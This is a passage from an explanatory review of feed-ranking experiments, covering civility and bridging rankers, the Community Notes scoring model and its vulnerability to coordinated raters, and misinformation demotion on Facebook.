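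The experiment can't show that this is what happened, because the results for the two rankers are statistically indistinguishable. They differ by 0.027, give or take about 0.05. One result was significant and the other wasn't, but that can easily happen when two rankers work equally well. The range of plausible effects for raising civil posts runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.02, which includes the other ranker's fall of 0.042. Raising civil posts alone may therefore work about as well as the other ranker, or not at all. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge summary says the experiment was too small to separate any of the rankers.

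The Challenge had no ranker that only lowered toxic posts, so it isn't clear whether raising civil ones contributes anything. It may not be necessary, since Piccardi and colleagues reduced dislike in the X experiment just by moving hostile political posts down. Their ranker also acted only on partisan hostility, while the Perspective rankers scored everything, including arguments about football and rude comments on recipes. This narrower focus may be why it appears to have had a larger effect in ten days than the Challenge's rankers had in months.

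Stray and colleagues dropped a score for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive comments. They left the toxicity of the posts participants saw for a later paper, so readers can see how far posts moved but not how much more civil the feeds became.

Jigsaw partly funded the two arms that used its scores. Its staff helped build the classifiers and are among the paper's authors, though the paper lists no competing interests. There is little sign that Jigsaw's involvement affected the results, since the team registered its plan before the rankers started and reported no significant effect for one of the Jigsaw-funded arms. The funding may have had more influence on the choice of what to test, because a different sponsor might have preferred a score for intolerance to one for curiosity.

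### Whether people spent less time on the platforms

The title of the Challenge's paper ends with "without Sacrificing Engagement". The extension checked every minute whether one of the three sites was open and in use. On an average day at their computers, participants spent about 5.5 minutes on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting people who didn't use a site as zero. The next table shows how many minutes a day each ranker added or removed, again with an asterisk for significance at the 5% level.

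| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). Total time on the three sites fell by about 2%, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The overall fall is significant under a looser rule that includes people who kept the extension for only two days.

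Stray and colleagues present these figures as the combined effect of all five rankers, but they probably describe only the two that used Perspective. They match the separate results for that pair to within 0.001 minutes on every site, whereas a simple average of the five rankers gives −0.29 on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The match may come from the statistical model, which compares people on the same calendar date who are the same number of days into the experiment. The model counts the control group's days from when the Perspective rankers started. The other three rankers started about a month later, so hardly any of their users had a counterpart in the control group.

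The title is therefore roughly right for the three sites combined, but it is an understatement for X and wrong for Facebook and Reddit. No company makes decisions for all three sites, so Meta doesn't benefit if its users spend the missing minutes on X. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but losses like a 7% fall in time have stopped changes at Facebook before. In 2020, for example, Zuckerberg wouldn't accept a material loss of MSI. The fall on Facebook is also consistent with the earlier experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced time there by about 10%.

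Nobody knows why time on X went up. X may have been ranking its feed badly even by its own standards, so almost any sensible change would have improved it. Stray and colleagues conclude more modestly that one can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between profit and public benefit. But Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%, so not every well-meant change helps. In the figures presented as pooled, likes, shares and other actions also rose on X, by about 20%, but fell by about 6% on Facebook, with no significant change overall. The team had planned to report actions per post seen instead, but a software fault spoiled the Facebook data.

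The losses also differed by political affiliation. Across the three sites, participants who weren't Democrats spent about 0.7 fewer minutes a day, while Democrats' time barely changed. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, but it is worth investigating because none of the trained raters behind the bridging attributes was a conservative. If conservatives find a feed ranked by those attributes less appealing, a platform that adopts it could lose them and would probably face accusations of bias. Polarization fell about equally in both groups.

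### Hiding toxic posts made people more anxious

Users can still reach a down-ranked post if they scroll far enough. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a July 2026 working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, tested what happens when toxic posts disappear from the feed altogether. It covers 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Some took part during the 2024 election campaign and others between May and September 2025.

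For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments that Perspective scored above 0.33 for toxicity. This threshold is low, so the extension hid many remarks that most raters wouldn't call toxic. For half of the treated group, it also hid posts with very high scores for alienation. Content above the toxicity threshold made up 7.8% of what the control group saw and almost none of what the treated group saw.

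Participants filled in two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression, covering worry, poor sleep and feeling like a failure. Symptoms worsened in the treated group by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group, which is 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 0.9 points out of 24 for depression. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, so the harm could be slight or fairly serious. Twelve weeks after the start, with the extension still running, the estimate was 0.13 standard deviations, though fewer people answered and the estimate is less precise.

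The paper also reports that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. That figure is more alarming than the average and probably less reliable. If scores followed a bell curve and everybody's rose by 0.15 standard deviations, the share would rise by only about 5 percentage points. The 12-point rise also depends on a rescaling that lowers the cut-off for depression from a score of 10 to 9. With the cut-off at 10, the rise is 9 percentage points.

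The harm doesn't seem to come from interference with a feed in general. Half of the control group kept an untouched feed, and the other half lost posts and comments at random. Random hiding didn't make symptoms worse, and its estimated effect was a slight improvement. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compared the treated group with the random-hiding group alone, the harm was 0.20 standard deviations. The extension hid about 8% of content in the treated group and 6% in the random-hiding group, but the extra 2% seems unlikely to explain the result. People in the treated group were also no more likely to say that their social media had changed, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of being in an experiment.

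### The loneliness explanation

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think hiding toxic posts made people lonelier. Suppose a man's cousin complains furiously about the local school board and calls its members idiots. Hiding the post spares him from reading the insult, but he also doesn't find out that his cousin is upset, or that the family is arguing about it in the comments. He logs on as usual but sees less from the people he knows.

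Several results fit this account. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the treated group, while anger and fear of missing out didn't change significantly. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary users rather than public figures and organisations. It was also clear for people who mainly used Facebook or X, but close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather more around subjects than friends.

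More surprisingly, when the researchers could tell which side a hidden toxic political post favoured, it was the participant's own at least three times out of four. Such posts may attack opponents, but the reader sees them as coming from allies. Democrats and Republicans both got worse when the posts were hidden, and independents hardly changed. This suggests that much of the toxicity in people's feeds isn't abuse from the other side, so a civility ranker will often demote people the user agrees with.

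The evidence for loneliness is weaker than the evidence for anxiety and depression. The loneliness questions were added to the survey late, so the main estimate comes from about 170 people, all from 2025. Participants from 2024 answered the questions only at twelve weeks, and among them the difference was small and not significant. Combining the two groups gives a rise of 0.21 standard deviations, which is still significant. The comparisons between types of user are even weaker, because the experiment didn't randomly assign anyone to have more friends in the feed or to prefer Reddit. People who spend all day on Facebook with their relatives may differ from Reddit users in many ways that affect their mood.

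The main result also warrants caution. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the analysis, though treatment didn't affect who dropped out. The result comes from a single working paper, and almost nobody would have predicted it. It appears to conflict with earlier research by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who found that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 became slightly happier. Both findings can be true if Facebook harms people through something other than toxic posts, such as unflattering comparisons with their friends. Another team should repeat the study with more people before any platform relies on the result.

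The experiment measured only the people whose feeds became cleaner, so its results don't include the benefit to people who would have been targets of the abuse, or any violence that moderation prevents. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore don't recommend that platforms stop moderating. They suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, letting users set their own thresholds, and moderating friends more lightly than public figures. Jigsaw, which makes toxicity filters, helped pay for this study too, though it probably hoped for a different result.

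### Why the Challenge found no change in well-being

If a less toxic feed were enough to cause this harm, the Challenge should have detected some of it. Under the ranker that raised civil posts and lowered toxic ones, well-being changed by 0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.05. The two experiments used the same kind of extension on the same three sites, and three researchers worked on both, so a difference in methods between rival teams is unlikely to explain the different results.

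Civility ranking moves posts down the feed instead of removing them, as filtering does. In the Challenge, the cousin's complaint might have dropped from fifth place to twentieth, where a user who scrolls would still find it. If hiding posts does harm by cutting people off from their friends, civility ranking should do less harm than filtering, because nobody disappears from the feed.

Two of the Challenge's other rankers complicate that explanation because they removed posts and still had no significant effect on well-being. Challenging Stereotypes removed about a fifth of each list, and Diverse Approval removed posts on political and social issues. However, both replaced what they removed with other content, and both selected posts for their politics rather than their toxicity. Neither changed the comments, where much arguing with friends takes place.

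The questions also differed. The Challenge asked people how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how interesting their days had been. The toxicity study asked about symptoms such as worry and hopelessness. Low well-being and these symptoms usually occur together, but a person can begin to sleep badly or feel like a failure without reporting a less interesting life. A better comparison would randomly assign people to reordering or hiding, use the same toxicity score for both, and give everyone the same questionnaire.

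### Small effects, measured on desktop computers

A change of 2 degrees means that someone who rated the other party at 20 out of 100 now rates it at 22. The Challenge's pooled effect is smaller and would move a person from the 50th percentile in partisan dislike to about the 49th. The increase in anxiety and depression symptoms would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

Stray and colleagues make a more favorable comparison. The gap between how warmly Americans feel about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so narrowing it by 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth, or about a sixteenth of the total increase. One-off exercises, such as watching a film about the other side or talking to one of its members, narrow the gap by about 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect tends to wear off. A feed's effect is smaller,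 but it could continue every day and reach millions of people who never signed up for an exercise.

The effects might have been larger if the extension had worked on phones. To join the Challenge, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only 8 or 9 minutes a day on the three sites. People misjudge their own use and spend time on other sites, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the rankers probably changed only a small part of what most participants saw, since their phones still showed the platforms' usual feeds. Stray and colleagues reasonably argue that this made the fall in polarization smaller. The same argument applies to the rise in anxiety when toxic posts disappeared, because the extension that hid them didn't work on phones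 either.

A larger dose needn't have a proportionally larger effect, and phone users may respond differently. People willing to install a research extension on a computer are an unusual group. Over 60% of participants in the Challenge and almost 70% in the toxicity study were Democrats or leaned Democratic. In the toxicity study, 31% had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression before the extension hid anything.

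People who rely on their phones also tend to use different services. All three experiments scored text, and the Challenge's rankers did not move videos or photos without captions. The results are therefore a poor guide to TikTok or Instagram, where a ranker would have to judge the civility of a facial expression or a tone of voice.

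## Ranking by approval across political divides

A civility score measures a post's wording. Bridging raises a post, whatever its tone, if people on opposing sides like it or the ranker predicts that they will. "The council has ignored these bloody potholes for three years" would lose points for toxicity, but drivers of every party might like it. Jigsaw's "bridging attributes", despite their name, score wording rather than approval.

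Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively or cooperate. A ranker can't measure that directly, so it needs a proxy. The proxy that platforms have developed furthest is "diverse approval", which a post earns when people who would normally disagree with its author react favourably, even if they disagree with the post. A conservative may think a liberal's post about gun control is mistaken but fair, although a like button doesn't record whether someone agrees with a post or only thinks it fair. A majority isn't enough either, because on a site where 70% of users lean left, a post can win a large majority without any approval from conservatives.

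### Two ways to add up approval

Polis, an online consultation tool that informed Taiwan's policy on ridesharing, lets participants vote on each other's comments. It groups people who vote alike, then scores each comment by multiplying its approval rates in the groups. Remesh, which the United Nations used in peacebuilding work in Libya, usually starts from groups that the organisers specify. It scores each comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. Both formulas give a low score to a comment that only one side likes.

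They can still differ on which comment bridges better. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one group of 70 people and another of 30, in which 60 of the 100 approve of a comment.

| Who approves | Polis score (product) | Remesh score (minimum) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of the 70 and all of the 30 | 0.43 × 1.00 = 0.43 | 0.43 |

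Polis ranks a comment with 30 approvers in each group above one with 42 in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, even though fewer than half of the larger group approve of the first comment. Its formula in effect counts pairs of approvers with one person from each group, which gives 900 pairs for the first comment and 756 for the second. Remesh favors comments with equal approval rates across groups. Someone has to choose between these definitions of balance before software can use one to rank comments.

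### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes adding context to posts that may be misleading. Other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note once enough raters "from different points of view" call it helpful. The algorithm infers these points of view from the ratings by finding people who tend to rate notes the same way.

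Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the model. For rater u and note n,

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this rater is.
- iₙ is the note's own term, the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line, which in practice tends to run from left to right. If both are on the same side, the product is positive and the model expects a higher rating.

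The algorithm looks for the values that minimise the following quantity, added up over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 · (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The last two parts penalize large values. The penalty on a note's own term, iₙ, is five times as heavy as the penalty on its position, fₙ, so when either could explain good ratings, the algorithm attributes them mostly to shared politics. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

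Suppose two notes are awaiting a decision. To keep the arithmetic short, let μ be 0.17, the value the algorithm finds in X's data. Let all raters be equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), with those on the left at −1 and those on the right at +1.

The first note has 100 ratings, all "helpful" and all from raters on the right. iₙ and fₙ would have to add up to 0.83 to predict these ratings perfectly. The penalties make fₙ five times as large as iₙ. The best fit is iₙ = 0.13 and fₙ = 0.67, so the note fails both tests.

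The other note has only 20 ratings. Nine of the ten raters on the left and seven of the ten on the right call it helpful. Shared politics can't explain approval from both sides, because any political position that raises the note's predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. The algorithm therefore attributes the approval to the note itself, with iₙ = 0.55 and fₙ = −0.10. X publishes the note, which scores higher with 16 favourable ratings out of 20 than the first note did with 100 out of 100.

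The real system estimates every rater's leniency and position together with the notes' terms. It also discards raters whose ratings match its decisions less than two thirds of the time. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists further safeguards at X, including a search for cliques of accounts that rate together and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings.

### Few notes appear, and they appear late

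Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm for their own notes in the United States. Neither shares its data with researchers, so most of what outsiders know comes from X, where by June 2025 about 1.15 million people had rated 1.9 million notes.

Truong and colleagues collect the main findings. X published 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, when most posts are well past their peak of attention. One study found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it to users. The share of notes that X published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Volunteers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, and the share of volunteers still active six months after their first note dropped from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Meta reported in mid-2025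 that it had published about 6% of its notes.

The notes that do appear seem to be good. Early research found volunteers about as accurate as professional fact-checkers, and several studies suggest that a visible note reduces the spread of a misleading post. Researchers agree less about whether notes reduce spread in the first hours after posting or for posts from influential accounts.

A low publication rate might only mean that most notes are bad. To measure how many helpful notes the algorithm misses, Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known helpfulness and leanings, then ran X's code on the simulated ratings. In a smaller trial with no polarization, where every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as X's, it missed more than 40% in most scenarios, and over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency.

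The algorithm also made the opposite error, publishing notes that didn't meet its own standard. When the notes were highly polarized, this was true of almost 80% of those it published. Many such notes may have fallen only slightly short, since in the mildest scenario the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones a perfect algorithm would have chosen.

### Why a feed is harder to rank than a note

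X can leave a note unpublished until the ratings come in, but a feed has to order hundreds of posts as soon as someone opens the app. Many of those posts are too new for anyone to have reacted to them, so a bridging ranker must usually predict approval.

Reactions to posts are also less informative than ratings of notes. Volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, whereas people like posts because they are funny or because a friend wrote them. X shows no note if none passes its threshold, but a feed always has a top post, and the surest way to win approval from both parties is to avoid politics. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that promoting puppy videos could raise diverse approval without improving political debate. A platform could limit the problem by comparing posts only with others on the same subject, so that puppy videos don't compete with posts about immigration.

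CNetS, a research group at Indiana University and a finalist in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, designed a ranker that uses ordinary engagement. It estimates the range of political views among the people who engage with a post and checks whether their responses are friendly or hostile. Angry replies therefore count against a post instead of for it, but the ranker can't assess a post until people have engaged with it.

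In a commercial feed, bridging would probably be one more weighted term in the score, alongside predicted likes and replies. Ovadya and Thorburn reported in 2023 that several major platforms had disclosed using bridging, though only in limited areas, and that Facebook's leaked documents mention experiments with patterns of positive interaction. Raising the weight on bridging lowers the relative weight on engagement, though lower moderation costs or users who stay longer might offset some of the loss.

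### Bridging did worse than a random feed

Few experiments have used real votes to compare a bridging feed with other feeds. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen built a miniature platform to do so in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), and published a fuller version of the study in 2026.

First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts that events would soon settle, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Each topic had six posts in favour and six against. Another 995 people, half of them liberals, then gave their own view of each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read a feed of three of the posts, and gave their view again. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings:

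- *Random*: any three posts.
- *Total engagement*: the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- *Personalized engagement*: the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own side.
- *Bridging*: the posts whose upvotes divided most evenly between liberals and conservatives.
- *Intelligence*: the posts with the most upvotes from the other side plus "passes" from the reader's own. The aim is to show people good arguments that their own side tends to overlook.

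Burton and colleagues expected bridging to bring opinions closer together and intelligence ranking to make forecasts more accurate. For each ranking, they repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants and measured how each group's views had changed. The table shows the chance that a group from the named ranking did better than a group from the comparison ranking, so 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging, on consensus | Intelligence, on accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence, on accuracy of individuals |
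| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| The other proposed ranking | 33% | 57% | 59% |

Bridging did better than personalized engagement, the ranking most like a commercial feed's, but worse than everything else, including three posts picked at random. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says that bridging "can help promote consensus", but on these figures that is true only compared with personalized engagement. Participants liked the personalized feed best and called its posts the most insightful, yet it did worst overall on both consensus and accuracy.

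Surprisingly, total engagement clearly beat intelligence ranking on accuracy, even though its readers gave their posts the lowest ratings for civility and the highest for emotion of any feed. It would have scored poorly on a civility measure.

This evidence is limited. Each feed contained three posts per topic, results varied a lot between topics, and three forecasts are too few to show that a ranking improves accuracy in general. Each ranking had only about 200 readers, so any two groups of 100 drawn from them had about half their members in common. The percentages therefore describe these readers and don't measure how often a new experiment would give the same result.

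The bridging rule was also weak because it measured how evenly upvotes were divided between the two sides and ignored how many there were. A post with five upvotes from each side would outrank one with 200 from liberals and 150 from conservatives, so some of the "bridging" posts may have had little appeal to either side. The product used by Polis or the minimum used by Remesh would have avoided this, and a repeat of the experiment should test them.

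### Who the two sides are

Any bridging score depends on dividing people into sides, usually along the main political divide. Community Notes places everybody on a single line. Truong and colleagues accept that one number may capture a country's main political division, but point out that people also differ by race, gender, age and class.

The score can then leave out people who belong to neither main group. Suppose a town has 45 people on the left, 45 on the right and 10 members of a religious minority, and someone posts that the minority's new prayer hall will ruin the neighbourhood. If 80% of the left and 80% of the right approve, the product of the two approval rates is 0.64, and the post appears to bridge the divide well. If the minority is counted as a third group and none of its members approve, the product falls to zero. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this problem and say that a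 platform may need to limit which kinds of agreement it promotes.

Blair and colleagues offer a mathematical remedy that doesn't require anyone to name the groups. Every comment divides the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. Their method measures how well a comment does on both sides of each division and averages the results. One version, "pairwise disagreement", scores a comment by how often the people who approve of it disagree with each other about the other comments. In tests on French election data and on comments from Polis, these scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own score.

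An average still gives more weight to the divisions that appear in more comments. If only one comment in ten divides the town over religion, that division accounts for only a tenth of the score, and the post about the prayer hall could still score well. To protect minorities, a platform would need something closer to a veto, like the minimum that Remesh uses, and it would again have to decide which groups get one.

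Some critics object to the goal of bridging itself, arguing that certain views don't deserve a bridge or that bitter conflict has sometimes driven social change. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that bridging is meant to make conflict more constructive, not to end it or move everyone to the centre. They also cite a study in which one intervention reduced dislike of the other party but increased support for partisan violence, which would have counted as an improvement under a ranker that optimised warmth alone.

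### Raters who work together

A score that rewards agreement between opponents gives people a reason to fake that agreement. In the example above, six extra "not helpful" ratings, three from accounts on each side, would lower the successful note's own term to 0.39 and keep it off the site. If all the extra ratings came from accounts that rate like right-wingers, it would take nine. Organisers therefore gain by running accounts that appear to disagree about most things. They could also use these accounts to get a bad note published, by having them rate like opponents for a few weeks and then agree on the note the organisers care about.

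Truong and colleagues simulated raters suppressing good notes. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they thought helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though the saboteurs weren't coordinating. The filter for unreliable raters failed at the same point, because it compares people's ratings with the algorithm's decisions, and by then the saboteurs were determining those decisions.

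Attackers who targeted only notes that leaned one way had to make up about 20% of raters. They reduced the share of targeted notes that were published from around 20% to 1% and hardly affected other notes, so the site would have seemed to work normally for everyone else. If honest raters were polarized or rated mostly their own side's notes, a much smaller group could do this, as few as 5% of raters in the worst case.

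Twelve percent of X's raters would be about 138,000 accounts, which is a lot to recruit. But most people never rate any given note, so a campaign against a few notes might need far fewer. X's search for cliques could catch some campaigns, and Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. They add that this requires knowing which way each note leans, which the algorithm can't always estimate reliably.

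### When a language model predicts approval

New posts have no votes, so ranking them by approval requires predicting how people will react. The Challenge's Diverse Approval ranker, which used a language model to predict the reactions of average Republicans and Democrats, had no significant effect on polarization. This result doesn't show whether the predictions were wrong or whether ranking by real approval from both parties would also have had no significant effect.

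The predictions may be unreliable. "The average Republican" covers both ranchers and libertarian programmers, so a model could get the average right and most individuals wrong. It could also rely on stereotypes and predict that no conservative would like a post about solar panels. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest surveying users about a small share of the posts they see and training a model to predict the answers. This takes more work than asking a language model to predict how a typical voter would react, but the platform could then compare the predictions with people's actual reactions and correct the model.

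### True notes that one side rejects

Bridging can also fail when everyone is honest and the predictions are perfect. Suppose a note correctly points out that a popular politician has misquoted a crime figure. Equal numbers of his supporters and opponents rate it, and 95% of the opponents but only 30% of the supporters call it helpful. With the same simplifications as before, the note's own term, which doesn't take accuracy into account, comes to just under 0.40, so X doesn't publish the note.

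Burton and colleagues make a related argument about whether sea levels will rise by more than a foot by 2100. That question has a true answer, so moving everyone towards a shared belief does no good if the belief is wrong. A crowd that disagrees may even forecast better, because individual errors can cancel out.

Defenders of bridging can reply that content approved by opponents tends to be accurate, and the good record of published notes supports them. But that record covers only the notes that passed, so it leaves out the correction about the crime figure and others that a politician's supporters didn't want to see. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that bridging may be too neutral a goal to use alone where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding.

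## Misinformation exposure as a ranking target

A platform that prioritizes accuracy over agreement could try to reduce misinformation exposure, the amount of false or misleading content that people see. It would usually do this by lowering the scores of posts it counts as misinformation, so the result depends heavily on which posts it counts.

### Counting false posts or unreliable sources

Nobody can check every post, so platforms and researchers estimate exposure to misinformation by counting either views of posts that fact-checkers have rated false or views of everything from sources with a poor record of accuracy.

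Suppose a user sees 1,000 posts in a week, 50 of them about news. Twenty of the 50 come from a health page that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, but fact-checkers have reviewed only one of those 20 posts, which they rated false. Counting false posts puts her exposure at 0.1%. Counting posts from unreliable sources puts it at 2% of her feed, or 40% of her news. Neither method counts a factually accurate but misleading story from a reputable newspaper.

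*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement so far of exposure by source, and covers what all active American adults on the two platforms saw around the 2020 election. A page, group, account or website counted as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, according to misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu's commentary for UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But for the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups.

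Other measures give quite different impressions. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, about 0.47% of the tweets with links pointed to sites that the rating company NewsGuard scored below 60 out of 100, but this measures what people posted, not what they saw. *Misinformation on Facebook got six times more clicks than factual news* (Dwoskin, 2021) reported on a study of the same election that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues studied. The two results are compatible because Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared untrustworthy sources with everything in the feed, including family photos, while the study Dwoskin reported on compared misinformation only with factual news and counted clicks.

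### Most of the exposure falls on a minority

About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. On average, these accounts received about 13 times as much of it as other accounts did.

This makes average exposure a poor target. A platform could cut total exposure by a fifth by removing untrustworthy sources from the feeds of the other 77%, who see little of them anyway, without changing the heaviest users' feeds. Median exposure would be an even worse target, because it could fall to zero without any change for the 53 million.

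Average beliefs are just as hard to move. In a review of Meta's 2020 election experiments, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that the experiments could measure effects on affective polarization only to within about 0.03 standard deviations. At that precision, a change confined to the most exposed 2.5% of users would have to be 1.2 standard deviations to show up in the average. That is more than American affective polarization grew in forty years (about 1.1 standard deviations).

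In a three-month experiment, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, which cut exposure to such posts in those feeds by about 70%. For both Facebook and Instagram, they measured ten outcomes, including whether people believed false claims, how well they could tell true claims from false ones, and how polarized they were. None changed measurably, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content, though the estimates for this group are less precise.

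The treatment was mild, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Meta had also introduced 63 emergency measures against falsehoods from early November 2020. UTS cites an estimate that these had already reduced untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*: people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may seek it out.

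The experiment therefore clearly succeeded in showing people fewer falsehoods, but did not detectably correct their beliefs. Showing fewer falsehoods still matters, because people may reasonably prefer not to be lied to even when the lie wouldn't have convinced them. A small effect on individuals also doesn't rule out a larger one on society. Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect, though he doubts for other reasons that social media is the main cause.

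### When a 90% penalty changes nothing

Platforms more often demote a suspect post than remove it. Demotion multiplies the post's ranking score by a number below 1:

final score = original score × (1 − penalty)

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Washington Post's reporting on leaked documents, reports that Facebook's penalties ranged from 50% to 90%. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and some posts reached a billion. The scores below are invented, except for the billion.

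| Post | Original score | Penalty | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend's holiday photo | 300 | None | 300 |
| False story with modest engagement | 400 | 90% | 40 |
| False story with enormous engagement | 1,000,000,000 | 90% | 100,000,000 |

The penalty drops the modest story well below the photo, but the enormous story still has over 300,000 times the photo's score. A post stays ahead of a rival after a 50% cut if it started with more than twice the rival's score, and after a 90% cut if it started with more than ten times. Demotion therefore works worst on the posts that people engage with most, which are also likely to spread furthest. Nieman Lab reported that one Facebook employee wrote of the "scary thought" that demotions of civic posts weren't working.

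Other parts of the formula could outweigh a penalty. Facebook multiplied the scores of some live videos by as much as 600. A false live video with a 90% penalty would still score 60 times as high as the same material in an ordinary post. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook lowered the maximum multiplier to 60, so the demoted video would still score six times as high.

A multiplier also does little for the users with the worst feeds. If nearly all of someone's candidate posts come from demoted sources, multiplying those posts' scores by 0.1 leaves them in the same order. A platform could avoid both problems by capping scores before applying the penalty, or by limiting how many posts from demoted sources one person sees in a day.

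The leaked documents don't establish how often demotion failed. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, by a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, warns that outsiders easily misread employees' internal posts. Facebook has since published a list of about three dozen kinds of content it demotes, but Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes* notes that the list omits the size of the penalties, so outsiders can't check the calculations.

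### Removing reshares also removed news

A platform can change how posts spread without deciding which ones are false, as Facebook did when it weakened downstream MSI. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) went further in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removing every reshared post from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election.

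Reshares had made up about a quarter of what people saw. Without them, the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third, according to a passage of the paper quoted in R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*. Political news seems to have fallen by 60%, from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives those two figures for untrustworthy sources, but this is probably a mistake, because the drop is too large and Cunningham puts political news at 6% of the control group's feed and untrustworthy sources at 3%.

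Participants whose feeds had no reshares also knew less about the news. Cunningham puts the loss at 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Guess and colleagues consider the loss clear among their participants but are less sure that it would extend to all Facebook users. Polarization and political attitudes didn't change significantly. According to Iyer's figures, time spent on Facebook fell by about 5%.

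A platform that tracked only misinformation exposure would have counted this as progress and missed the loss of knowledge, which matters if the goal of fighting misinformation is better-informed users.

In the companion experiment, the chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The chronological feed was therefore better by civility but worse by source reliability. Content from untrustworthy sources may have increased because a chronological feed has no scores for demotions to reduce. If so, demotions were limiting that content in Facebook's ranked feed, despite the problem with very high scores.

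### Facebook's reduction of news

In February 2021, Meta began testing a broader change that reduced political content in feeds, and by July 2022 it had extended the change worldwide. It tightened the policy in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025.

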